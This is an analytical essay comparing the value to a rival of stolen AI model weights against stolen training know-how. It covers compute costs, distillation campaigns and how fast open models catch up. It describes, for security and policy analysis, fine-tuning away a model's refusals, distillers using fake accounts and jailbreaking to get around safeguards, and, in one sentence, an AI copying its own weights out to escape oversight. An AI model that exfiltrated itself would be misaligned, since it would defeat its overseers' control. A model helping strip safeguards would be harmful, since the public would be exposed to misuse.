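# Are algorithmic secrets worth more to a rival than stolen model weights?

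## What are model weights and algorithmic secrets, and why compare them?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods and know-how that let a developer train models more cheaply or make them more capable. A leading AI developer has both, and a rival company or foreign state might steal either. Stealing the weights would give the rival a finished model, while stealing the secrets would give it knowledge of how to make such models. That knowledge may be worth far more than the weights or almost nothing, depending on who the rival is. The comparison also matters for security, because protecting a file on a server is very different from protecting ideas that researchers carry in their heads.

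### How a model comes about

The language models behind products such as ChatGPT are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. A weight is the strength of one connection. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes of storage, so the product of an enormous industrial effort fits on a consumer hard drive.

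Before training begins, engineers choose the network's architecture, meaning how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism lets the model pick out the parts of a text relevant to the word it is processing. Engineers don't choose the values of the weights, which come only from training.

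The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how training proceeds from there. Developers first gather text and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter for quality. In pre-training, they run this material through the network, and whenever the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make that mistake less likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but still needs refining. In post-training, developers fine-tune the base model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, to make it follow instructions or reason through problems step by step. Once the model is in service, every answer it gives requires more computation.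 Researchers call this inference, and they distinguish the inference compute used each time a model runs from the training compute used to make it.

Weights are the end product of this process, while developers can discover secrets at any point along the way. Examples include a better data filter, a way to keep a large training run stable, and a reward scheme that does not teach the model to cheat. A model's training recipe is the full set of choices behind it, from architecture and data mix to the order of the training stages. Developers of the most advanced models disclose rather little of their recipes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that this is partly to protect trade secrets.

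*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, treats training as a fixed cost whose product is "non-rival", meaning that once the weights exist, any number of copies can run without anyone paying for training again. Inference costs money with every use. A thief who copies the weights therefore avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference.

### Effective compute

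Nobody sells algorithmic secrets on an open market, so they have no price. The usual measure of their value is how much computing power they save. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, call one algorithm twice as good as another if it reaches the same result with half the compute. Effective compute is the training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

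Suppose a developer and a rival each use 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for a training run, but the developer's methods need only a quarter as much compute to reach the same performance. The rival would need 4 × 10²⁵ operations to match the developer's performance, so the developer's methods have a compute-equivalent gain of 4. If the rival steals those methods and can make them work, it can match that performance with its next run of 10²⁵ operations. Without the theft, it would need four times as many chips or four times as long.

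The idea predates the current AI race. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) used it to estimate that the effective training compute of the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018, but left open whether hardware or algorithms had contributed more. The idea is also a simplification. Ho and colleagues, for instance, measured improvements in pre-training but not post-training, so their figures leave out a good part of what a modern developer would want to hide.

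### What counts as a secret

The most careful inventory of algorithmic secrets comes from RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) defines "algorithmic insights" as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition excludes model weights, raw datasets and common knowledge in the field, so a new way of cleaning data counts as an insight but the cleaned data do not. The report sorts insights into three classes by the stage at which they take effect, and gives examples of each that researchers have since published.

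Training-time insights improve the model before or during the main training run. A good example is the "Chinchilla" result of 2022, which concerns how to divide a fixed budget between a bigger model and more data. The underlying scaling law, as Ho and colleagues set it out, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text; N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so with a fixed budget, doubling the size of the model means halving the data. The Chinchilla work showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. Ho and colleagues calculate that correcting this cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the leading models of the time. The exact factor depends on the size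 of the model, so the improvement is scale-dependent, and a thief with a small computer would not get the same multiple as a thief with a large one.

Post-training insights are cheaper to apply. InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, started from an existing base model. The researchers fine-tuned that model on worked examples, trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and then used reinforcement learning to make the first model produce answers that the second scored highly. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turned a text predictor into a model that does what its user asks.

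Inference and deployment insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use. For example, PagedAttention (2023) lets one chip serve more requests at once by allocating memory in small blocks, much as an operating system does for ordinary programs. This helps because a model writing an answer must keep intermediate results for all the text so far, and nobody knows in advance how long the answer will be.

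The three examples differ widely in how hard they would be to steal. The Chinchilla finding fits in a sentence, whereas a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Experts at their workshop thought even the transformer's attention mechanism, perhaps the most consequential idea in the field, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

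### Where the two overlap

Stealing weights also means stealing some secrets. RAND (2024) remarked in its earlier report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The weights are stored as large tables of numbers, and the count and dimensions of these tables largely reveal how many layers the network has and how wide they are.

The weights file reveals much less beyond the architecture. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are a fair test of this. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines such a release as including the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces for the model), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model. A weight thief could hardly hope for more. But *Comprehensive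 Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, And other SoTA* (2025) finds that the developers of models such as LLaMA and DeepSeek-R1 often withhold the training data, the training schedule and the optimisation settings. This suggests that these details can't simply be read off the weights, though developers may also have legal reasons for withholding them.

Morris and colleagues tried to work backwards from a model's weights to its training data. They assumed an attacker who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning and knows which optimisation method the developer used. For each document in a large public collection, they calculated the direction in which training on it would move the original weights. They then picked documents that together would move the weights towards their final values, and trained a model on that selection. When sorting news stories into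 four topics, the new model was right 80% of the time, compared with about 65% for a model trained on randomly selected documents and 88% for one trained on the real data. On a harder task with fourteen categories, the method reached only 60%, again compared with 88% for the real data.

The method finds a usable substitute for the data, at least on easy tasks, but it does not recover the data themselves. The test conditions favored the attacker, because the models had at most three billion weights and the target was a small fine-tuning set rather than the vast corpus used for pre-training. A thief who takes only the final version of a frontier model would also lack the "before" copy that the method uses.

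The boundary between weights and algorithmic secrets may shift. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) trains a network to predict the mixture of sources in other models' training data from their weights, with an error 25% lower than that of earlier methods of the same type. Its experiments are small, controlled stand-ins for the real problem. If such methods worked on frontier models, stolen weights would reveal more of the training recipe.

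The record of what did not work seems hardest to extract from stolen weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported $5.6 million in compute for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and test runs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare this with an outside estimate of well over $500 million for the company's total spending on hardware. Much of that hardware served other purposes, so the difference does not measure spending on failed experiments. Still, the final run is clearly a small part of what a developer pays to learn how to build a model. Failed experiments leave no legible trace in the finished weights, so a thief who wants to know which ideas to avoid needs the developer's notes or its staff.

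Weights also contain some traces of the methods used to train them, but a rival who steals even a complete description of those methods must still pay for a training run to get weights.

### Using a model and building the next one

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a thief with the weights of a frontier model can run or fine-tune it immediately, without any research of its own. An algorithmic insight gives the thief what they call a "generative advantage", because the thief can apply it to successive generations of models and adapt it to its own equipment. They give the example of RLHF. A rival that obtained the technique before its publication would have had no model to deploy, but it could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

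This holds only for a thief with the chips, data and engineers to carry out a stolen training recipe. Anyone else can do little with the recipe, except perhaps sell it to someone better equipped. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish two sorts of value but measure neither, and they expressly decline to quantify what the theft of any particular insight would cost. They claim only that certain insights are more valuable "in some respects" than any single model.

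Whether secrets or weights matter more is disputed. Some argued in 2024 that secrets matter more for now, because the laboratories are already working out the methods behind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They argued that those methods could be worth as much to a rival as a computing cluster ten or more times larger, whereas a stolen copy of GPT-4 would be of little use without the secrets. They expected the order to reverse near AGI, when a thief could use a stolen model to do AI research. RAND's 2024 report gave priority to protecting the weights, because they are the product of everything that went into training (a reported $78 million for GPT-4 alone) and a thief needs only the architecture and some inference compute to exploit them. RAND also argued that weights are easier to secure than an architecture, which an engineer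 can memorise. This second reason concerns where defence is feasible and doesn't show that weights are worth more to a thief, so the two positions conflict less than they appear to.

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on four factors. Depreciation is the rate at which a stolen asset loses value as better or free substitutes appear. Effective compute measures how much hardware the secrets can replace. Persistence describes whether a stolen method still helps with the next generation of models, or whether the field has moved on or found it independently. The fourth factor is the thief's own resources, especially chips and skilled people, without which the other three hardly matter for algorithmic secrets.

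Thieves also differ in what they can steal, and RAND grades them by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. OC1 is roughly one amateur with several days and $1,000. OC2 is one capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 is ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider with access to sensitive material. OC4 covers the ordinary operations of leading state agencies, with about 100 specialists, a year and $10 million. OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with about 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. These budgets cover only the break-in, so a disgruntled researcher in OC3 may steal an excellent training recipe but have no chips to run it on.

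## What can a rival do with stolen weights?

A thief still needs chips to use stolen weights. A few dozen can run a frontier model for a small team, while serving the public takes tens of thousands or more. Several ways of changing the model or using it to train another require a number in between.

### Running the model in private

A stolen model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights would take 25 of them. The chips also have to store intermediate results for every conversation, so assume the thief uses 32, or four standard servers. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips would cost just under $1 million. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token (a word or piece of a word). If that lets each chip produce 500 tokens a second, all 32 would produce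 about 1.4 billion tokens a day. Two hundred hackers or analysts could each use a million tokens a day and leave most of that capacity idle.

Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center, considers these running costs negligible compared with the cost of training. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, he says inference usually costs less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, while training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Inference for the 200 people would therefore cost at most $1,000 a day. Running the model also takes some machine-learning skill, but Nevo considers that a minor obstacle.

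A rival that runs the stolen model on its own chips also escapes the controls a developer can apply to its customers, such as monitoring what they ask, blocking dangerous requests and closing accounts.

Some safeguards are part of the weights, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. A thief can undo this by fine-tuning the model on a modest set of examples in which it complies, which takes far less computation than the original training. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short list of possible motives, includes making such "helpful-only" models for mass surveillance, bioterrorism or weapons development. For these purposes, it hardly matters whether the model is the newest. Nevo points out that a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer releases a better one.

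### Training the model further

A thief can also fine-tune the model for a new task, such as finding flaws in a particular country's industrial software. This takes more memory than running the model, because the usual training methods store several extra numbers for every weight. At about 16 bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs 16 terabytes, or 200 of the 80-gigabyte chips. Another method trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so it needs little more hardware than running the model. Either way, the thief needs good examples of the task or a way to score the model's attempts.

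A more ambitious rival could build its next model by training the stolen one further, on more text or with extended reinforcement learning. Researchers did something similar on a small scale when they built Alpaca and other models on Meta's LLaMA. The rival saves the cost of pre-training but needs its own training cluster, data and experienced staff. It also has to work out suitable settings for a model whose earlier training it did not see, and has to keep an architecture that someone else designed for different hardware. This use therefore suits a competent AI developer with a weaker model of its own far better than a criminal group.

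Training the stolen model further doesn't give the rival the original training recipe. But Banerjee says a thief might be able to extract algorithmic secrets by asking the model for them if the developer had trained it on internal documents. A reader objected in the comments on his post that current frontier models probably weren't trained on such documents. Banerjee also thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the secrets too.

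### Distilling it into another model

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), and the student can be much smaller. A student with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on two of the chips above. A rival that wants a narrow set of abilities can therefore distil the stolen model into a student that is far cheaper to run. The rival can also use its own architecture for the student, which makes the theft harder to recognise.

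Anyone with paid access to a model can collect its outputs and try this, but having the weights makes it easier. When a model writes text, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 6% and Melbourne 2%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. A paying customer typically sees only "Canberra", while a thief with the weights can see all the probabilities at every step. A student model can learn from them which wrong answers are nearly right and how confident the teacher was. This is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens.

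The thief also sees the model's full reasoning, which some developers hide from customers, and can run as many queries as its chips can handle. It can get answers that the developer's filters would have blocked. Someone distilling through a paid account has trouble collecting the model's most dangerous knowledge because the developer tries to block access to it.

Generating synthetic training data is a broader version of the same use. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes how a developer might have a model attempt many proofs or computer programs, check which ones work, and add the best to the next model's training data. For material that is harder to check, such as essays, the developer could have the model write many drafts, revise them several times and keep only the best. The model can also filter poorer documents out of human writing. A thief could do all of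 this with a stolen model without anyone noticing an unusual number of requests.

### Distillation through ordinary access

Rivals may already get much of this benefit without stealing any weights. The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). In it, the company accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly used proxy services that resell access. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

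According to Anthropic, DeepSeek tried to obtain Claude's reasoning by asking it to write out, step by step, the thinking behind a finished answer. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, so that Claude could act as the reward model in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI collected material on coding, data analysis and software tool use, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

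The campaigns apparently grew. The table compares the figures from February with those Anthropic published in September, as reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

| Developer | Exchanges, February account | Exchanges, September account |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
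| MiniMax | over 13 million | – |
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | – | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

These counts are a rough guide at best. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier told the US Senate of 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between April and June. The later count covers May to July, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives a peak of nearly three million exchanges a day. Even if Alibaba had kept up that rate throughout July, it would have added only about 93 million exchanges, for a total of some 122 million, which is still below the later count. Anthropic must have attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba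 after writing to the Senate. Some of the traffic also served the companies' customers as well as collecting data, since Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed live customer conversations through Claude and then trained on the replies.

The US government took up the accusations in April. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. Kratsios promised to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. Defense One (2026) noted that he named no companies in the memorandum. He wrote on X that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxies and "jailbreaking", prompts designed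 to get around a model's safeguards.

Kratsios said that foreign actors could not replicate the full capabilities of the American models this way, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). ASIS International reports that he was concerned these actors could sell products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

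In September the NSA, CISA and FBI made a stronger claim. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of making distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies say distillation considerably shortens development and lowers its cost, but not by how much. At least one detail is doubtful. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out.

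The next day, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). American companies do appear to use it on Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. However, Moonshot publishes that model's weights for anyone to use, while Anthropic's complaint is about fraudulent accounts and breaches of its terms. The ministry, as reported, defended distillation in general but did not address particular campaigns.

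Large-scale distillation is probably happening, since several American companies have reported it independently, but how much it has contributed to any Chinese model is much less certain. Before the September advisory, Just Security wrote that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one developer. In the advisory, the agencies made further accusations but did not measure distillation's contribution.

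The size of that contribution matters here because the more a rival can learn from outputs alone, the less it gains by stealing the weights. A rival has little reason to steal them just to produce outputs in bulk. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges in the February account come to 32 billion tokens, which a thief with the weights and 32 chips could produce in about 23 days. Through paid access, a rival can get a similar quantity without breaking into anything or using its own chips. The weights are worth stealing for what paid access doesn't provide: the probabilities, the hidden reasoning and the blocked answers.

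Better defences against distillation would widen that gap. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported, on early evidence, that new safeguards had cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that the main change was to restrict access to Claude's reasoning. No outsider has confirmed the figures. Distillers also buy records of conversations that other people have had through legitimate accounts, as Tom's Hardware reports, and Anthropic can't easily tell these conversations from normal use. But if the defences hold, rivals that relied on Claude's outputs will have more reason to want its weights.

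### When running the model costs more than training it

Everything so far assumes that a thief can afford to run the model well. Ord argues that running it could become the main expense. He imagines that training compute stays at about GPT-4's level, while developers improve performance by using 100 times as much compute on each task, mostly by letting the model reason for longer. Stolen weights would then save the thief only the cost of a GPT-4-scale training run. Anyone who used the model as widely as people use today's leading models would spend far more on the reasoning than the training had cost.

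Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of spending, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Increasing inference compute a hundredfold (two orders of magnitude) improves performance about as much as increasing pre-training compute 25-fold (1.4 orders of magnitude). A thief who can't run the extra inference would therefore have a model that performs as though its developer had used only a twenty-fifth of the training compute.

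How much this matters depends on the number of users. The next table compares a small team with a mass-market service, using the same assumptions as before (32 chips produce 1.4 billion tokens a day and each chip costs $30,000). It also assumes that demand is steady all day, so a real service would need spare chips for busy hours.

| Use | Ordinary inference | 100 times as much inference |
|---|---|---|
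| 200 people, 1 million tokens each per day | 32 chips, $1 million | 480 chips, $14 million |
| 100 million people, 10,000 tokens each per day | 23,000 chips, $700 million | 2.3 million chips, $70 billion |

The difference in scale largely explains why Nevo calls inference costs negligible while Ord expects them to dominate. Nevo is mainly worried about a few people using a model to do serious harm, and a state intelligence service could supply the 480 chips they would need even for heavy reasoning. Ord's argument applies to a rival that wants to use the model across an economy, which takes an enormous number of chips whether or not the rival steals the weights.

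The argument also depends on when developers use the inference compute. Ord himself considers the possibility that they use it during training instead, as with AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search program used the network to look many moves ahead and find better ones. The developers then trained the network to predict those better moves directly, and repeated the cycle. Each round stored the results of a long search in the weights, so a later user could get them with much less compute. If language models improve in this way, stolen weights become more valuable, because the thief benefits from all that inference without having to run it. Developers can use inference compute both during and after training, so Ord's argument lowers the value of weights only to the extent that a trained model still needs long reasoning.

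### Would selling access pay?

Banerjee thinks a thief would fail to make money by selling access to the stolen model over the internet. He argues that a country such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices, so customers would stay with OpenAI.

A developer with lower running costs can undercut a thief, even though the thief has no training costs to recover. Suppose a million tokens cost the developer $2 to produce and the thief $4, and the developer charges $10 to pay for its research. The thief could charge $8 and make a $4 profit. But the developer has already spent the money on training, so it gains from any sale above $2. If it cuts its price to $3, the thief can match it only by losing money on every sale. Banerjee's conclusion therefore holds wherever the developer is willing and able to compete.

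It is weaker where the developer does not sell at all. The proxy networks show that people in China will go to some trouble to use Claude. A Chinese company that sold access to a stolen copy would face no direct price competition from Anthropic there, but it would have to beat the proxies and China's own models, which may be hard. Four of the world's five most-used models in early September were Chinese, according to figures Chen and Li cite from OpenRouter, an industry tracker. A stolen model would have to be clearly better than these to be worth the trouble.

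Banerjee also considers the theft of a model its developer has not yet released. He assumes the developer would respond by releasing its best model and undercutting the thief. But governments can interfere with this response. Chen and Li, citing the *Financial Times*, report that the United States temporarily used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Under such a restriction, a thief could sell the stolen model abroad while the developer could not.

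A public service would also expose the theft. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to give a particular response only after a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on any suspicious service. The diplomatic damage from discovery would deter most states from selling access openly or publishing the weights, though activists who believe all models should be open might publish them anyway. Selling the weights to another government would be quieter. Banerjee guesses that some governments might pay $100 million or more, but doubts the weights are worth that much if open-weight models are only a few months behind.

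He also lists a case in which an AI system, rather than a human thief, copies its own weights to computers outside its developer's control to operate without oversight. Among human rivals' motives, he gives more importance to early access to an unreleased model, provided the model speeds up AI research. A rival can't buy or distil the outputs of an unreleased model, so paid access is no substitute for stealing it.

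## How quickly do stolen weights lose their value?

Stolen weights lose value only relative to the alternatives. Better models appear at the frontier, free open-weight models catch up, and the thief's own engineers may learn to build something as good. Economists usually express depreciation as a yearly percentage, but for a single model it is easier to ask how many months each of these changes takes.

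### How fast the frontier moves

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one scale with arbitrary units, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. To measure how fast the best models improve, Epoch fitted a straight line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year. A line fitted the same way to the older, non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by only 6 points a year.

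A model rarely stays in first place for long. Based on the release dates of those 13 models, the median time between records was about seven weeks, and the gaps ranged from 16 days to three and a half months. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, still held the record when Epoch collected its data on 1 September.

A stolen model loses little value just because another model takes first place. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5's record on Epoch's index by 0.3 points, which is well within the margin of error, and a rival with a stolen copy of GPT-5 would hardly have noticed the difference. The gap that builds up over a year matters much more. Even then, index points don't translate directly into commercial or military usefulness, and Epoch can't test models that developers keep private, so the index omits them.

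### When a free model catches up

A rival has little reason to steal a model once anyone can download an equally good one. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Epoch recalculates the models' index scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores. The test is generous to open models because one counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. If its score has to be strictly higher, the lag grows to six months.

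The gap in points supports the longer figure. The best open model scored 8 points below the best closed one on average, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points, so open models don't seem to have been closing it.

Epoch says its method may understate the gap, partly because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't train for. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that companies hosting open models sometimes run them badly, which lowers their scores and makes the gap look larger than it is.

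CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much the choice of test matters. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026 that was probably the best open-weight model at the time. On a public set of software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 42% and 61%. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which is six months older. In April, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier. Using a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis, yaroslavvb calculated a smaller gap of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026).

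Estimates for hacking ability fall in much the same range. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, for which it gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. AISI also ran models on simulated networks, including "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On these networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

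This apparent narrowing may not last. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Lyptus Research estimates that open models lag by 5.7 months, based on how long the tasks take people, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the newer GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on cyber benchmarks in October.

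Most of these estimates measure the age of the closed model that today's best open model can match. Someone who steals a model on release day needs to know how long it will take for a free equal to appear. Epoch also counts from the last day the matched model still led, whereas the thief has the model from the start of its lead, perhaps seven weeks earlier. The scores in Epoch's September data allow a rough check. The table lists every record-setting reasoning model that an open-weight model had equalled by then, and dates Kimi K3 from the planned publication of its weights at the end of July.

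| Closed model | Release | Open-weight model that matched it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 8 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 6 |
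| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Kimi K3 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 6 |

The median is about seven months. Individual rows are unreliable because a difference of a point or two, which is within the margin of error, can move a date by months. But the average is clearly above four months, and no open model had matched the three newest record-setters by 1 September, so four months is best read as the short end of the range.

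### The falling price of the same ability

Free models also become cheaper to run, while the cost of running a stolen model is fixed by its architecture. AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

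These are advertised prices, which include the developer's profit margin. A thief pays only for chips and electricity, so it would save less by switching to the free model. The comparison also covers only tasks that were easy for both models. Still, profit margins alone are unlikely to explain a 45-fold difference within five months. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A thief who needs a few dozen expensive chips to run the stolen model might by then be able to do the same work on a gaming computer with a free model.

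### When the thief could have built its own

A criminal group will probably never train a frontier model, so the stolen weights stay useful to it until free models catch up. For a leading Chinese developer, the weights may also lose their value if its own models overtake the stolen one.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scores 157 on Epoch's index, just above GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out in February. If Moonshot had stolen GPT-5.3 Codex on release day, it would have had a better model of its own about five months later. A company that doesn't publish its best weights can be ahead of open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max passed Gemini 3 Pro in May 2026, six months after Gemini's release, while the first open-weight model to pass it took eight months.

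The lag also depends on the ability in question. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at coding the visible part of websites and apps, although earlier estimates had put China 6 to 12 months behind. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. Moonshot could therefore still have gained a good deal by stealing a model for cyber operations, though it would have gained little by stealing one to design web pages.

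These dates reflect whatever help the Chinese developers had, including any distillation of American models. Better defences against distillation would slow those developers down, so a stolen model would keep its value longer. A thief can also slow the model's loss of value by training it further.

### How long the advantage lasts

Suppose a thief copies a model's weights on the day it comes out. If a free equal appears after four months, as Epoch's headline figure suggests, the frontier will by then have gained

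14 × 4/12 ≈ 5 points

which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Pro. If the free equal takes seven months, the frontier will be about 8 points ahead. The thief does not have the model to itself during this time, because the developer's customers can use it too, though only under the developer's controls.

The result depends heavily on the date of the theft. A thief who copies the weights three months before release gains three extra months in which no customer or other rival can use the model, while one who copies them three months after release may get only a month of value from them.

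If the developer never releases the model, how quickly the stolen weights lose their value depends on how far the model is ahead of public ones. If it scores 5 points above the best public model, public models as a whole take about four months to catch up, and free models take another four to seven months.

| When the thief copies the weights | Free equal four months after a public model | Free equal seven months after a public model |
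|---|---|---|
| 3 months after release | 1 month | 4 months |
| On release day | 4 months | 7 months |
| 3 months before release | 7 months | 10 months |
| Model never released, 5 points ahead | 8 months | 11 months |

The figure in the last row may be too low, since rivals can't distil a model they can't use. A model that is unusually good at one thing would also keep its value longer. Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend on an index that Epoch AI built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. If open models keep to their usual lag of four to seven months, they would need 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview at hacking.

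### Does a better model make the stolen one less dangerous?

Stolen weights may lose value to a rival developer once the next generation of models arrives, because the rival cares how its model compares with others. They can still be useful to a thief who wants to cause harm. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo accepts that newer models matter for competition between countries, but says he worries most about abuse, which a newer model does nothing to prevent. On this view, the danger depends on whether the stolen model passes some absolute threshold of ability.

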